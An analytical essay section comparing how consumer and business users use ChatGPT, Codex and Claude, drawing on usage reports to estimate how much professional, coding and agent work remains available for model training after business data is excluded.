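Older reports suggest that coding has been prominent on business plans for some time. OpenAI's *ChatGPT usage and adoption patterns at work* reports that programming, writing, research and analysis together made up most messages in an organisation's first three months. The company's 2025 report on enterprise customers found coding spreading beyond programmers, with coding messages from non-engineering teams up 36% in six months, according to Digit.fyi. But the heaviest users sent 17 times as many coding messages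 as the median user, the largest gap for any task, LeadDev reports.

OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that about a fifth of Enterprise messages went through a Custom GPT or a Project. These are versions of ChatGPT that people set up in advance with instructions and company documents. A message sent through one may be short and look ordinary but depend on instructions or documents that the user never typed. Individual users can set up similar tools, but there is no matching figure for them.

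All these percentages describe chat, which no longer accounts for most of what the models produce for businesses. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Codex generated 64% of the combined output tokens of ChatGPT and Codex among enterprise customers.

### Which differences hold up

The table puts the 2025 consumer study beside *How Organizations Use AI* and *B2B Signals*. Few of its rows allow a direct comparison.

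| Measure | Individual plans | Business plans | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages for work | 27% in June 2025 | Presumably most | In direction only |
| Writing | 24% of all messages, 40% of work messages | The most common use | In rank, for work messages |
| Programming | 4.2% of all messages | Almost half of messages from software and data engineering teams | No: all users against particular teams |
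| Technical staff's own messages | Technical Help is 37% of work messages from people in computer-related jobs | Coding is almost half of messages from software and data engineering teams | Roughly: Technical Help also includes mathematics and data analysis |
| Analysis and calculation | 3.4% of all messages, of which data analysis is 0.4% | A tenth of messages from finance teams | No: all users against one team |
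| Technical how-to questions | No separate category | One of the largest categories by messages | No |
| Looking things up | 24% of all messages, 13.5% of work messages | Topic overviews and market research reach many users but produce few messages | No: the business side splits this into several categories |

Consumer and business conversations clearly differ in how much they concern work. In June 2025, 73% of messages on individual plans were unrelated to a job. Employees do use company accounts for personal matters, and students use some of these accounts for coursework, but either use would have to be implausibly common for business plans to match that share. Removing business conversations must therefore raise the share of personal use in the pool, as the loss view claims.

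The work itself looks much more alike. Writing is the most common work use on individual plans and the most common use on business plans, and programmers bring technical problems to both. On this evidence, the work messages that stay in the pool are a fair guide to the subjects of those that leave it, at least for chat, which favours the retention view. However, no one has compared the difficulty of the two sets. The 2025 study also stops before the business data begin, so some of the remaining differences could reflect newer models and habits.

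Coding is probably more common on business plans than on individual plans, but perhaps not by much. If engineers make up 11% of active users, send an average number of messages, and devote about half of them to code, their coding alone would make up about 5% of ChatGPT Enterprise messages. Data scientists and the growing number of non-engineers who write code would add to that. On individual plans, coding made up between 2.8% and 4.2% of messages. These numbers come from different samples, so the comparison is only a rough estimate.

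They do allow a more realistic version of the earlier calculation of how far the exclusion lowers a task's share. Suppose that coding makes up 10% of business chat and 3% of individual chat, and that business plans again hold an invented 30% of all conversations. The exclusion then lowers coding's share from about 5% to 3%. That drop is 0.3 × (0.10 − 0.03), or about two percentage points, compared with nine in the earlier example. Coding loses about two-fifths of its share, but a company could restore it by picking coding conversations somewhat more often.

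The evidence for a difference in data analysis is weaker. Data analysis accounts for 0.4% of use on individual plans and 10% in finance departments, but the business category also includes scientific and engineering calculation. Adding mathematical calculation to the individual figure raises it to 3.4%. Finance presumably does more calculation than most departments, so the average across a whole company could be close to that.

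OpenAI could probably replace most of these estimates with measurements. It sorted messages from individual plans with a classifier that has 53 categories. The main text of *How Organizations Use AI* gives 60 categories for business messages, but its appendix lists 53. If these are the same 53, OpenAI has already sorted messages from both kinds of plan into the same categories, and publishing each category's share for both in the same month would show how far they differ.

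## How far do Claude's app conversations and API traffic differ?

Anthropic has published part of the comparison that is missing for ChatGPT. Its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people and firms use Claude, began in February 2025. For the Index, Anthropic has sorted conversations from individual plans and requests from API customers in the same month into the same categories, and published the shares. The business data covers API traffic, not employees' chats on company accounts, so the Index and OpenAI's enterprise studies cover different parts of what the contracts exclude.

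### How the Index labels conversations

Every edition of the Anthropic Economic Index up to March 2026 drew on about a week of use. For the first, Anthropic took around a million conversations from the Claude app and kept only those about work, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). A tool called Clio analysed them and gave researchers totals and summaries instead of individual chats. The September 2025 edition, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), sampled app conversations whether or not they were about work, and added a million API transcripts.

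Claude labels each transcript with a task, such as modifying software to correct errors, from O*NET, an American catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation. Anthropic then adds up the tasks by occupational group and uses the share in "computer and mathematical" to measure coding. Because the label describes the task rather than the person, a student's homework program counts the same as an engineer's bug fix.

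Claude also classifies each transcript by how the person and the model divided the work. Anthropic calls a transcript "automation" when the person hands over a whole task, perhaps with a little feedback, and "augmentation" when the person learns from Claude, works through a task with it or asks it to check something.

The labels are approximate. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, January 2026) describes testing new classifiers against a human researcher's judgement, using a small set of app transcripts that users had sent in with feedback and, for the API, internal and synthetic data. Anthropic claims only that the results point in the right direction. The labels also depend on the labelling model. When Appel and colleagues relabelled their August 2025 app conversations with an older Claude model, automation was 45% instead of 49%. Anthropic changed models again for the next report and found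 that automation had fallen by four points. A change of that size between editions may mean very little. Comparisons between the app and the API within one edition are safer because they don't depend on a change of model.

Besides using O*NET, Claude groups similar requests and names each group, but in the September report Anthropic withheld any such group with fewer than 500 conversations or 250 accounts. In a sample of a million conversations, a kind of request that makes up less than 0.05% of use therefore doesn't appear as its own group. As a result, the Index provides a good deal of information about common tasks such as debugging but almost none about rare ones such as drafting a shipping contract.

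### Which accounts are in the samples

The app sample in the September 2025 report came from Claude Free and Pro. The January 2026 report added Max, the most expensive individual plan. A page that cites *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) has a copy of the March 2026 report's data, which labels the app sample "Claude AI (Free, Pro, and Max)". None of the three samples is listed as including Team or Enterprise, so since the January report the app sample has covered the same plans as the conversations available for training.

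Claude's app sample is still a looser match for the conversations available for training than the 2025 study of ChatGPT, which excluded everyone who had opted out of training. Anthropic does not mention doing this when it describes its samples, so the app figures presumably include people whose conversations it may not train on. The August 2025 sample also predates Anthropic's new consumer terms, from a time when the company did not train on consumer chats by default. The November 2025 sample is the first taken after Anthropic had made all consumer users choose whether to allow training on their chats.

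The API sample covers only first-party requests, since Anthropic leaves out those sent through cloud platforms. In August 2025, the sample came from customers who accounted for roughly half of first-party use.

Neither sample therefore includes employees' conversations in Claude's business apps or the requests firms send through cloud platforms, which are two large parts of what the contracts exclude. Hospitals and banks may well prefer to reach Claude through a cloud company they already trust with their records. If they do, the Index leaves out some of the work most central to the loss view.

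### Similar subjects, less study

In August 2025, computing tasks made up 36% of Claude's app conversations and 44% of its API requests. Coding was the most common use of both. Several other fields had almost the same share of each, including science at 7%, management at 3%, and business and finance at 3%.

The API's other leading uses were also largely technical. Debugging web applications and resolving software problems each made up about 6% of requests, and building and testing AI systems made up about 5%. Marketing and other professional writing accounted for 4.7%, and processing business and recruitment data for 1.9%.

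Education differed much more than coding, making up 12.3% of app conversations and 3.6% of API requests. Arts and media, which includes a lot of writing and editing, made up 8.2% of app conversations and 5.2% of API requests. These gaps are partly due to coding's larger share of API requests, which leaves a smaller share for everything else. But even excluding coding, education made up 19% of app conversations and 6% of API requests.

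This result is much like the one for ChatGPT. Firms and individuals use the model for overlapping subjects, but individuals use it more for their studies and private lives. If we consider only subjects, the retention view fits the evidence well.

The way firms use the model differs more. Appel and colleagues classed 77% of API transcripts as automation and 12% as augmentation, whereas app conversations split almost evenly between the two. Firms that used the API for complex tasks also tended to send long inputs, such as files and data. Across tasks, doubling the input went with only about 30% more output (calculated from the paper's elasticity of 0.38). The excluded requests may therefore differ from the pool mainly in how much material comes with them, which a count by subject doesn't show.

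### The November 2025 comparison

The January report used samples from 13 to 20 November 2025 and added several measures, including whether a transcript was for work, how long the task would take a person, and whether Claude seemed to have succeeded.

| Measure | Claude app | First-party API |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 46% | 74% |
| Task handed over with little back-and-forth | 32% | 64% |
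| Ten most common tasks, share of all use | 24% | 32% |
| Computing and mathematical tasks | 36% | 52% |
| Office and administrative tasks | 8% | 15% |
| Education tasks | 16% | 4% |
| Arts and media tasks | 11% | 6% |
| Time a person would need without AI | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Judged successful | 67% | 49% |

(Another chapter of the same report puts the computing shares at 34% and 46%, so the gap was either 12 or 16 points.)

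Work made up 46% of the app's use, coursework 19% and personal use 35%. The work share was far above the 27% in ChatGPT's individual plans the previous June. In one large group of software requests, Claude classed 64% as work. If the same rate held for all the coding in the app, professional coding would make up about 22% of app conversations, or nearly half of all the work there. This is a rough extrapolation from one group, but it suggests that the pool at Anthropic contains more than a little professional coding.

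API traffic was more concentrated in a few tasks than app conversations were. Fixing software errors made up 10% of API requests, compared with 6% of conversations in the app. Office work was also growing in the API traffic, and Anthropic mentions cold sales emails, invoice processing, labelling emails, and booking appointments. None of these tasks is especially difficult, which is a problem for the loss view, because much of what the contracts remove seems to be routine, high-volume work.

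App users also gave Claude more autonomy, meaning more say over how to do the task. This is consistent with the automation figures because the two labels measure different things. A request to translate a paragraph into French hands over the whole task but leaves Claude very little to decide, while someone who plans a business over twenty messages may let Claude decide much more.

Tasks in the app appear harder, since they are longer and users more often bring something they couldn't have done alone, but some of this difference probably comes from the way Anthropic recorded the two channels. An app record can be a whole conversation, while an API record is one prompt and one reply, because API requests contain nothing that links them to earlier exchanges. A coding agent that reads a file, edits it and runs the tests may produce three records, each looking like a small task. The first two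 may also look unsuccessful, since the bug is still there. The app's higher success rate could reflect this or, as Anthropic suggests, users' ability to correct Claude as they go.

### Requests and jobs

The same problem affects the coding gap, because the 44% in August 2025 is a share of API requests and the 36% is a share of app conversations. A fair comparison would require grouping the requests into jobs, which nobody outside the customers' firms can easily do.

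Suppose that a coding job takes k times as many requests as any other job. Coding's share of API jobs is then

(0.44 / k) / (0.44 / k + 0.56).

This is 44% with k = 1, 36% with k = 1.4 (the same as in the app), and about 7% with k = 10. Coding agents work in many steps, so a k well above 1.4 is easy to believe, although other software built on the API also works in steps.

The August figures show that coding makes up a large share of individual exchanges, but not that API customers bring a larger proportion of coding jobs than app users do. The contracts therefore remove a lot of coding data if a company trains on separate steps, but may not lower coding's share at all if it picks whole jobs at random.

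The difference in coursework is more reliable. Splitting coding jobs into many records lowers the share of every other use on the API, but education's share was still much smaller there than in the app after coding was excluded. This is also to be expected, since students mostly type their questions into an app.

### After November 2025

The March 2026 report, *Learning curves*, covers 5 to 12 February. Use of the app had become more varied, with the ten most common tasks falling from 24% to 19% of conversations. On the API, their share was 33%. Anthropic (2026) attributes part of the change to coding that moved from the app to the API, where Claude Code had come to make up a large share of the sample. Claude Code also runs on individual plans, so coding that moves to it from the app may still be in the trainable pool.

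Computing tasks made up 34% of app conversations in November and 35% in February, but these figures aren't comparable because Anthropic switched to a newer version of the occupation codes in between. Anthropic also reports that since August 2025 the share of computing tasks had fallen by 18% in the app and risen by 14% on the API. If these are relative changes, as seems likely, the app's share had fallen from 36% to about 30% and the API's had risen from 44% to about 50%, widening the gap from 8 points to about 20.

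That supports the loss view, but with a qualification. Claude Code splits a job into smaller API calls, which Anthropic labels as separate tasks, so the shift to agents raises k in the formula above while also moving coding to the API. With shares of 50% and 30%, a k of about 2.3 would account for the whole difference.

Automation on the API also fell sharply between November and February, so the 77% from August 2025 no longer describes it well. Two business uses at least doubled their share of API requests: sales outreach, such as researching possible customers and drafting emails to them, and automated trading, such as monitoring markets and proposing investments.

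In the app, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%, which leaves about 46% for work, the same as in November. School holidays explain some of the fall in coursework, which dropped by 12 points in countries where most students were on break and by 5 points where term was under way. Anthropic also says its Super Bowl advertisements brought in many first-time users during the sampling period.

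For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic replaced the one-week samples with continuous ones and counted Cowork, its product for longer office tasks, together with chat. Personal use was around 35% on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. With equal traffic every day, the weekly average would be about 39%, close to February's figure. Anthropic found the same weekend rise on the first-party API, from a lower level. Part of the API traffic evidently follows people's free time, so it is unlikely that every request comes from a firm's back office.

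### Why Claude's app contains so much coding

In the summer of 2025, computing tasks made up 36% of conversations in the Claude app, while technical help of all kinds made up about 5% of messages on ChatGPT's individual plans. Counting messages instead of conversations doesn't explain the gap, because the ChatGPT figures are probably close to shares of conversations too. The categories explain only a little of this sevenfold difference. O*NET contains only tasks that people do for a living, so a vague question about a spreadsheet formula may be classed as computing because no other category fits better. In the June 2026 edition, which sorts conversations by what Claude produced, code and other technical work still made up about a sixth of chat and Cowork conversations.

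Appel and colleagues give three reasons why software is the most common use of Claude: Claude is good at code, developers take up new tools quickly, and a developer, unlike a doctor, can usually start without anyone's approval. The last two apply just as well to ChatGPT, so they explain why coding is popular but not why it is so much more popular on Claude. That leaves Claude's strength in coding, and the reputation that came with it, as the explanation for the difference. Axios suggested the same about the first edition's figures.

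The size of the audience probably also matters. The world has a limited number of programmers, so when a chatbot has hundreds of millions of weekly users, most of them are not programmers. Differences among Claude's users give this some support. In February 2026, people who had joined a year earlier used Claude for personal matters in 38% of their conversations, compared with 44% for the newest users. Typical tasks for long-standing users included AI research and work with git, a tool for tracking changes to code, while newcomers asked for haikus, sports scores and food for a party.

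Evidence from comparing countries is weaker. Coding made up over half of Claude use in India, where use per person was low, compared with about a third worldwide. But across all countries in the September 2025 report, coding's share had no statistically reliable relation to use per person.

The same contract terms affect ChatGPT and Claude differently because their mixes of use differ so much. Assuming that business use is 30% of the total, an invented figure, excluding it reduced coding's share at ChatGPT by about two-fifths in the earlier estimate. For Claude, the same calculation uses the API to represent all business use. With the August 2025 coding shares of 44% for the API and 36% for the app, excluding business use lowers coding from 38.4% of the total to 36%, a loss of one-sixteenth. With the February estimates of 50% and 30%, coding falls from 36% to 30%, a loss of one-sixth.

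The API may well account for more than 30% of Claude's use. Anthropic drew samples of the same size from both channels, so the Index gives no idea of how big each one is. If the business share were 70%, the February figures would take coding from 44% to 30%, a loss of about a third. Even then, the pool would contain ten times the share of coding that ChatGPT's individual plans had in mid-2025, when programming was about 3% of messages. (In absolute numbers ChatGPT may still have more, given its size.)

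The contracts remove a lot of office processing from Anthropic's pool, along with a lot of work in which a program rather than a person receives the answer. This leaves coursework with a larger share of the pool than it has of Claude's use as a whole. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to correct for different gaps if they wanted their training data to match all of their traffic.

### Are Claude's users too unusual to generalise from?

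About 30% of respondents to Anthropic's spring 2026 survey worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers. The survey left out infrequent users, so it may exaggerate the gap, but Claude's users clearly differ from the general public.

Anthropic's own training pool consists of whatever Claude's users type. Even if those users are unusual, the evidence isn't flawed as a description of that pool, because if a third of what they type is code, a third of the pool is too.

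Claude's usage shares don't carry over to other companies, as the comparison with ChatGPT shows. Some of the differences between its app and API probably do, because they depend more on how people reach the model than on who they are. Whichever company's model they use, students will do their coursework in an app, and software will send tasks through an API with little conversation. I would expect less coursework and more automation on OpenAI's API than in ChatGPT too, but I see no reason to expect the same coding gap.

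The API sample counts requests, not firms, and the reports don't break the traffic down by customer. One company with a popular coding tool could send more requests than thousands of small businesses combined, so the API's coding share could reflect a handful of products. If one of them moved to a rival's model, the share might drop without any change in what most firms want from AI.

### Who is behind an API request

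Anthropic refers to its API sample as enterprise data because it "mostly represents enterprise use", but the firm that pays for a request often didn't write it. A quarter of the API transcripts in November 2025 were unrelated to work. Some of these presumably came from members of the public using another company's app, perhaps to practise a language or plan a trip. Customer service is also common on the API, and those questions come from the firm's customers, who may have a billing problem, for example.

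All of this traffic is under commercial terms, so the contracts keep some ordinary consumer conversations out of training along with the professional ones. Excluding the consumer conversations takes little away from the training pool, since people ask the same sorts of things in the Claude app. The view that excluding this traffic is a loss therefore depends on the traffic coming from professionals, and an API record rarely shows whether it does. A request to explain a clause in a lease looks much the same from a solicitor's research tool as from a website for tenants.

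API records also show little of the product around the model. A record includes the instructions and files that the firm sent, but not what the firm's software did with the answer. A drafted email may have gone straight to a customer or waited for an employee to approve it, and Anthropic would label both as automation. The difference matters for alignment training because a model that works unsupervised has to catch more of its own mistakes than one whose drafts are checked by a careful employee.

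## How much professional and agent work stays on free and individually paid accounts?

The retention view depends on how much professional work people do under consumer terms, both in ordinary chats and in agent sessions. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on both, but the figures usually combine free and paid accounts, so it is hard to tell which type of account the work comes from.

### Free accounts and paid accounts

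Free and paid individual accounts fall under the same training rules, but people who pay for a chatbot probably use it for different tasks than free users do. The main results of the ChatGPT and Claude studies don't show how the tasks differ. Chatterji and colleagues had daily records of each user's subscription plan, but their main text reports topics for Free, Plus and Pro combined. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), which studies OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, Codex, also combines the individual plans.

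Anthropic's March 2026 report has one result for paid accounts alone. Paying users of the Claude app chose Opus, the most capable of the three classes of model in the report, for 51% of their use, including 55% of computing tasks and 45% of education tasks. These figures don't measure how often people do each kind of task. They still matter a little for training, because free accounts don't have access to every class of model, so feedback on the strongest models presumably comes mostly from people who pay.

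The Epoch AI survey quoted earlier comes closest to comparing free and paid use. Among employed people who paid for their own subscription, the share who used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks was about halfway between the share for those on free plans and the share for those whose employers paid. But the survey measured the balance between work and personal use, not the amount of either, so someone who asks two work questions a week on a free plan counts the same as a subscriber who runs a coding agent all day.

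### Professional work in ordinary chats

Message records are better evidence of work on personal accounts than surveys are. Chatterji and colleagues warn that people may not report their AI use accurately, and several of the surveys quoted earlier came from companies that sell protection against unapproved AI use. A classifier can mislabel messages, but it doesn't rely on employees to disclose their AI use.

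Among ChatGPT users with individual accounts and a public job history, those in management and business sent 50% of their messages for work. The share was 48% in engineering and science and 40% in non-professional jobs such as clerical and service work. It also rose with education, from 37% for users without a bachelor's degree to 46% for those with one and 48% for those with some graduate education. About half of that difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for occupation, age and other characteristics.

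Across all users, a much smaller share of messages was for work, 27% in June 2025, partly because many users are young. Among users who gave an age, those between 18 and 25 sent about 46% of the messages, and only about 23% of messages from users under 26 were for work. The pool therefore includes many professionals who use ChatGPT for work about half the time, and many young people who use it mostly for other things.

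An employer's approval of a free or individually paid account doesn't affect whether its conversations can be used for training. A manager who secretly drafts a budget on ChatGPT Plus and a consultant who pays for Plus as a business expense both add a work conversation to the training pool, provided neither has opted out. Surveys of unapproved use count only the manager, so they can miss a lot of the professional work done on these accounts.

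The work in these chats is often advice. People in computer-related jobs asked for information or guidance in 47% of their work messages, compared with 32% for people in non-professional jobs. A chat in which a programmer asks why a database is slow can teach a model how to explain a technical problem and when to admit uncertainty, but it provides little practice at finding the fault, changing the settings and checking that nothing else broke.

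### Codex on individual plans

Johnston and colleagues give the best evidence on agent sessions because they measured Codex use separately on individual and business plans. All six researchers list OpenAI as an affiliation, and two, Holtz and Tambe, worked on the study as paid contractors, so the study is largely the company's own account of its product.

| Codex use, June 2026 | Individual plans | Business and Enterprise |
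|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% |
| Codex's share of ChatGPT and Codex output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% |
| Codex users who mainly developed software | About 59% | About 68% |
| Codex users who mainly did other work or study | About 30% | About 26% |
| Codex users who mainly did personal tasks | About 8% | About 4% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% |

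(The three rows on what users mainly did are sums of the study's detailed categories, which omit very small groups.)

Under 1% of users on individual plans use Codex, but it accounts for 16.5% of tokens. The average Codex user's Codex output is therefore at least about 20 times the average individual user's ChatGPT output (16.5/83.5, divided by 0.01). A random sample of users or conversations would contain few agent sessions, while a sample drawn by tokens would contain many.

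The study gives no totals, but its percentages allow a rough estimate of how much Codex work stays on individual plans. For every 100 tokens of ChatGPT output, individual users generate about 20 in Codex and business users about 172. Individual plans therefore produce more Codex output than business plans if they produce at least 8.7 times as much ChatGPT output.

In December 2025, OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users and more than 7 million workplace seats, or about 114 users for each seat. Suppose that a business user generates ten times as much chat output as an individual user, which is an invented figure. Individual plans would then produce about 57% of all Codex output. If the number of seats had doubled by June while the number of individual users stayed the same, the share would be about 40%. A reasonable guess is about half, before subtracting the output of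 users who opt out of training.

Counting people gives a similar answer. The Next Web reported five million weekly Codex users. If people in 17.3% of 7 million seats used Codex, they would account for 1.2 million of those users, leaving 3.8 million on individual plans. With twice as many seats, about 2.6 million would be on individual plans. These estimates mix weekly and monthly figures from different dates, but they make it unlikely that the contracts remove nearly all agent sessions.

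Business and individual plans differ more in the kind of software work than in the amount. People who deploy software and keep it running made up 11% of Codex users on business plans and 5% on individual plans. Back-end engineers, who build the parts of a system that users don't see, made up 10% and 5%, and data engineers 3% and 1%. Students and academics were more common on individual plans, at 7% compared with 2% on business plans. This supports a narrow version of the loss view, in which the pool has plenty of coding but too little maintenance of large systems that a business depends on. But 5% of 2.6 million people is 130,000, so back-end work is scarce only as a proportion.

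Some of the coding on individual accounts is probably not professional. The classifier gives the developer label to software development in general, so someone building an app to track their houseplants could count as a full-stack engineer (someone who works on every part of an application).

### Long tasks in the trainable pool

Johnston and colleagues also estimated how long people's Codex tasks would take an experienced person without AI. They sampled individual accounts that had allowed training, so these estimates directly describe the pool available for training. The sample also confirms that the training choice applies to Codex, although the permission may not cover every file Codex opens. GitHub's opt-out rule for individual Copilot accounts works much the same way.

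In May 2026, 70.2% of the sampled users made at least one request that would take a person more than an hour, up from 35.4% in December. The share who made a request that would take more than eight hours rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, 80.6% made a request that would take more than half an hour.

These are shares of users, not of requests, so they could rise just because each person sends Codex more requests. If one request in a hundred is for a task that long, about 3% of people who send three requests will have sent at least one of them, compared with 26% of people who send thirty. Also, a model estimated the length of each task from the request, and nobody timed the work. Neither problem matters much for the retention view, which depends on long tasks being in the pool, whatever the reason for their growth.

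Agent-like behaviour also occurs outside Codex. In one week of June 2026, ChatGPT used an external tool, such as web search or a program that runs code, in 21.9% of its turns, compared with 60.3% for Codex. Most of those ChatGPT turns were presumably short, but they give a model some practice at choosing a tool and reading the result.

### Where the Economic Index puts Claude Code

Anthropic's Index is harder to use for this question because it sorts sessions by product and connection, while whether Anthropic may train on a session depends on the account. The March 2026 report counts Claude Code within API traffic, and the June report lists it separately. Neither report's main text divides Claude Code sessions by plan.

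Coding that moved from the app to the API may have gone to Claude Code on the same programmer's Max subscription, where it can stay in the pool of conversations left for alignment training. It may instead have gone to an employer's API access, which takes it out of the pool.

More coding stays in the pool than a comparison of the Index's app and API samples suggests. If the March API sample included sessions from Pro and Max subscriptions, the Index overstated how much coding the contracts exclude. If it didn't, those sessions were missing from both samples, and the Index understated how much coding individual plans contain.

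The size of the error depends on numbers that Anthropic hasn't published. The earlier estimate was that coding made up about 50% of API requests in February. If half of those coding requests came from Claude Code, and half of the Claude Code requests came from individual subscriptions, removing the subscription requests would lower coding's share of the remaining API traffic to 43% (37.5/87.5). The removed requests would count as individual use.

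Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) shows more clearly what happens in these sessions, but not who pays for them. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Writing new code made up 25% of sessions and fixing code 26%. Another 17% involved operating software, such as deploying or monitoring it, and 13% produced analysis or prose.

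Over those seven months, fixing code fell from 33% to 19% of sessions, while analysis and writing roughly doubled to 20%. If individual subscribers followed the same trend, the pool gained agent sessions in ordinary office work as well as in programming.

Weekend use suggests that people use Claude Code for both work and hobbies. Anthropic found that back-end architecture, API debugging and data storage fell most at weekends, while AI agent design, automated trading and games rose most. Some people may do both on one subscription, but the figures don't show how many.

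### One prompt and many actions

An agent session can stay in the pool and still contain little feedback. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same tasks, and the rest came from a different mix of outputs. Cowork also carries out long tasks by itself, so the gap between Claude Code and chat alone is probably wider.

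The choice of model explains only part of this. Opus handled 54% of Claude Code sessions and 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. Among conversations that used Sonnet, a less expensive model, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher.

When users delegate more of a task, such as writing a blog post, they have fewer chances to leave feedback in the record. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. Over 13 rounds, a user has up to 12 chances to say that a draft is too formal or gets a fact wrong, but a user who sends only one prompt can give feedback only by rating the result.

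Coding sessions usually contain more conversation than that. Anthropic found that a typical interactive session has about four turns, with Claude taking around ten actions after each prompt. That gives the user about 40 actions to react to and three later messages in which they might do so. If the user says a result is wrong, the mistake could be in any of the ten or so preceding actions. The study also excluded runs in which a person or program gives Claude Code a single prompt with no further conversation, so the average number of turns across all use is probably lower.

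Software can record whether code passes tests and whether the programmer commits it (saves it to the project's history), and these records can partly substitute for human reactions. Anthropic used such signs, along with explicit approval from users, to identify what it calls verified success, meaning full success backed by hard evidence. People in software jobs reached it in about 30% of sessions, and people in other jobs in about 26%. Many of the remaining sessions succeeded at least partly.

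Essays, sales plans and legal memos have no equivalent of a failed test. If someone corrects an agent's report in a word processor, the AI company never sees the corrections. Tests can show that a program works, but alignment training also covers judgments that tests don't measure, such as whether an agent should ask before it deletes a folder.

Even a session with only one prompt is useful, because the first prompt is often the hardest request. Johnston and colleagues found that the first message in a Codex thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for work that would take a person over an hour. A company can have a new model attempt the task in that first prompt and grade the result, though it would usually need the project's files as they were when the prompt was sent.

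Business users who delegate more will also leave fewer reactions, so the contracts aren't the cause of the lost feedback. But anyone who holds the retention view can't treat every retained session as equally useful, because when a subscriber moves a task from chat to an agent, the task stays in the pool and much of the feedback disappears.

### Agents inside companies

On business plans, agents already produce most of the output. Codex's 64% share of enterprise output tokens, quoted earlier, also appears in OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* and is almost the same as the share in the Codex study. OpenAI explains that the percentage reflects both how often people use Codex and how much output its tasks produce, so it doesn't mean that 64% of employees, or of their requests, had moved to agents.

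Output is also concentrated among a few heavy users. Codex produced 88.3% of all output tokens for engineers on business plans, but only 26.8% of the average engineer's. For legal staff, the figures were 17.6% and 1.9%.

With averages that low, a high growth rate can mean few added users. Between February and the summer of 2026, weekly enterprise Codex users grew 108-fold in legal work, 41-fold in both sales and recruiting, and 26-fold in marketing, compared with fivefold in engineering. A firm that went from one lawyer on Codex to 108 would match the legal figure by adding 107 people, while one that went from 1,000 engineers to 5,000 would have added 4,000.

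Most of the excluded agent work is still technical. Coding and system or agent operations made up nearly 75% of agentic messages in OpenAI's enterprise sample. System or agent operations accounted for 32% of messages even in recruiting, and coding accounted for almost 60% in design teams. As of mid-2026, then, the work excluded by the contracts was mainly of a kind that individual plans also contain.

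That could change soon, since agents are spreading through other professions, including on individual plans. According to OpenAI, the number of non-developers using Codex grew 137-fold on individual plans between August 2025 and June 2026, compared with 189-fold on business plans. Both groups started small, but their growth was similar, so these figures are no evidence that agent work outside programming is confined to companies.

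The excluded output may also be less varied than its volume suggests. Firms in the top 10% for AI use generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms in June, up from 2.6 times in January. If a few firms produce much of this output, many of the tokens may come from similar jobs on the same systems.

### How many people opt out

Except for the figures on long Codex tasks and the ChatGPT message shares, these estimates of what stays on individual plans include people who have opted out of training. Correcting them would require opt-out rates for each plan, and preferably separate rates for agent users. Anthropic's announcement of its training choice gives no such rates. OpenAI can evidently identify the accounts that allow training, since both of its studies filtered on that setting.

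Agent users have good reasons to opt out of training. Their sessions can contain a client's code, and Anthropic keeps chats and coding sessions for up to five years if the user allows training, or 30 days if not. A freelancer with one cautious client may switch training off and leave it off for all other work.

Suppose, as an invented example, that people who opt out produce 60% of Codex output on individual plans and 20% of ChatGPT output. Codex's share of the tokens left for training would fall from 16.5% to 9%. If individual plans produce half of all Codex output, a fifth of it would remain available for training.

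That could still leave many people. If 60% of 2.6 million individual Codex users opted out, about a million would remain. But those who opt out may have the most demanding professional work, while students and hobbyists stay. Comparing the work people do with the setting on and off would reveal this difference, which an overall opt-out rate would hide.

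## What happens to legal and medical conversations?

A count by topic can hide the loss of professional conversations about health and law, because it puts patients and hospital doctors in the same category. Patients mostly use individual plans, whereas doctors who work with patient records have legal reasons to use a business plan or a product built on the API.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people hold 700 conversations on individual plans and 300 on business plans and the API. Fifty of the individual conversations are about health, including one from a clinician at work. Six of the business conversations are about health, including five from clinicians. Excluding the business conversations from the pool raises health's share from 5.6% to 7.1% but lowers the clinicians' share from 0.6% to 0.14%.

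### One test result, two requests

A patient might see a potassium reading slightly above the normal range in an online test report, paste only that line into a chatbot and ask whether it is serious. The patient may not know what potassium does, or that some blood pressure drugs raise it. A good answer includes a plain explanation of the number, questions about medicines, kidney disease and symptoms, and clear advice on when to call a doctor.

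A hospital doctor sees the same potassium reading while drafting a discharge summary, the document that tells a patient's regular doctor what happened in hospital and what to do next. The doctor gives the chatbot days of notes, test results and drug charts. A good summary might include only one line on potassium, saying that the test should be repeated in a week because the hospital restarted a drug. An explanation of potassium would only get in the way. The hard part is leaving out nothing important, inventing nothing, and noticing that Thursday's chart still lists a drug that the team stopped on Tuesday.

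Legal requests differ in a similar way. A tenant who has kept a dog in breach of their lease might quote the clause about pets and ask whether the landlord can evict them. They may not realise that the answer depends on where they live, or that a time limit in the landlord's letter has already started. To answer well, the chatbot should ask about both, set out the options and suggest where to find legal help.

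A lawyer reviewing a supply contract uploads the whole document, perhaps 60 pages, along with the client's standard terms. The lawyer wants a list of clauses that depart from those terms, with new wording for each. To answer well, the chatbot must also look for missing terms, such as a limit on the client's liability, and check whether a definition on page 3 changes a promise on page 40.

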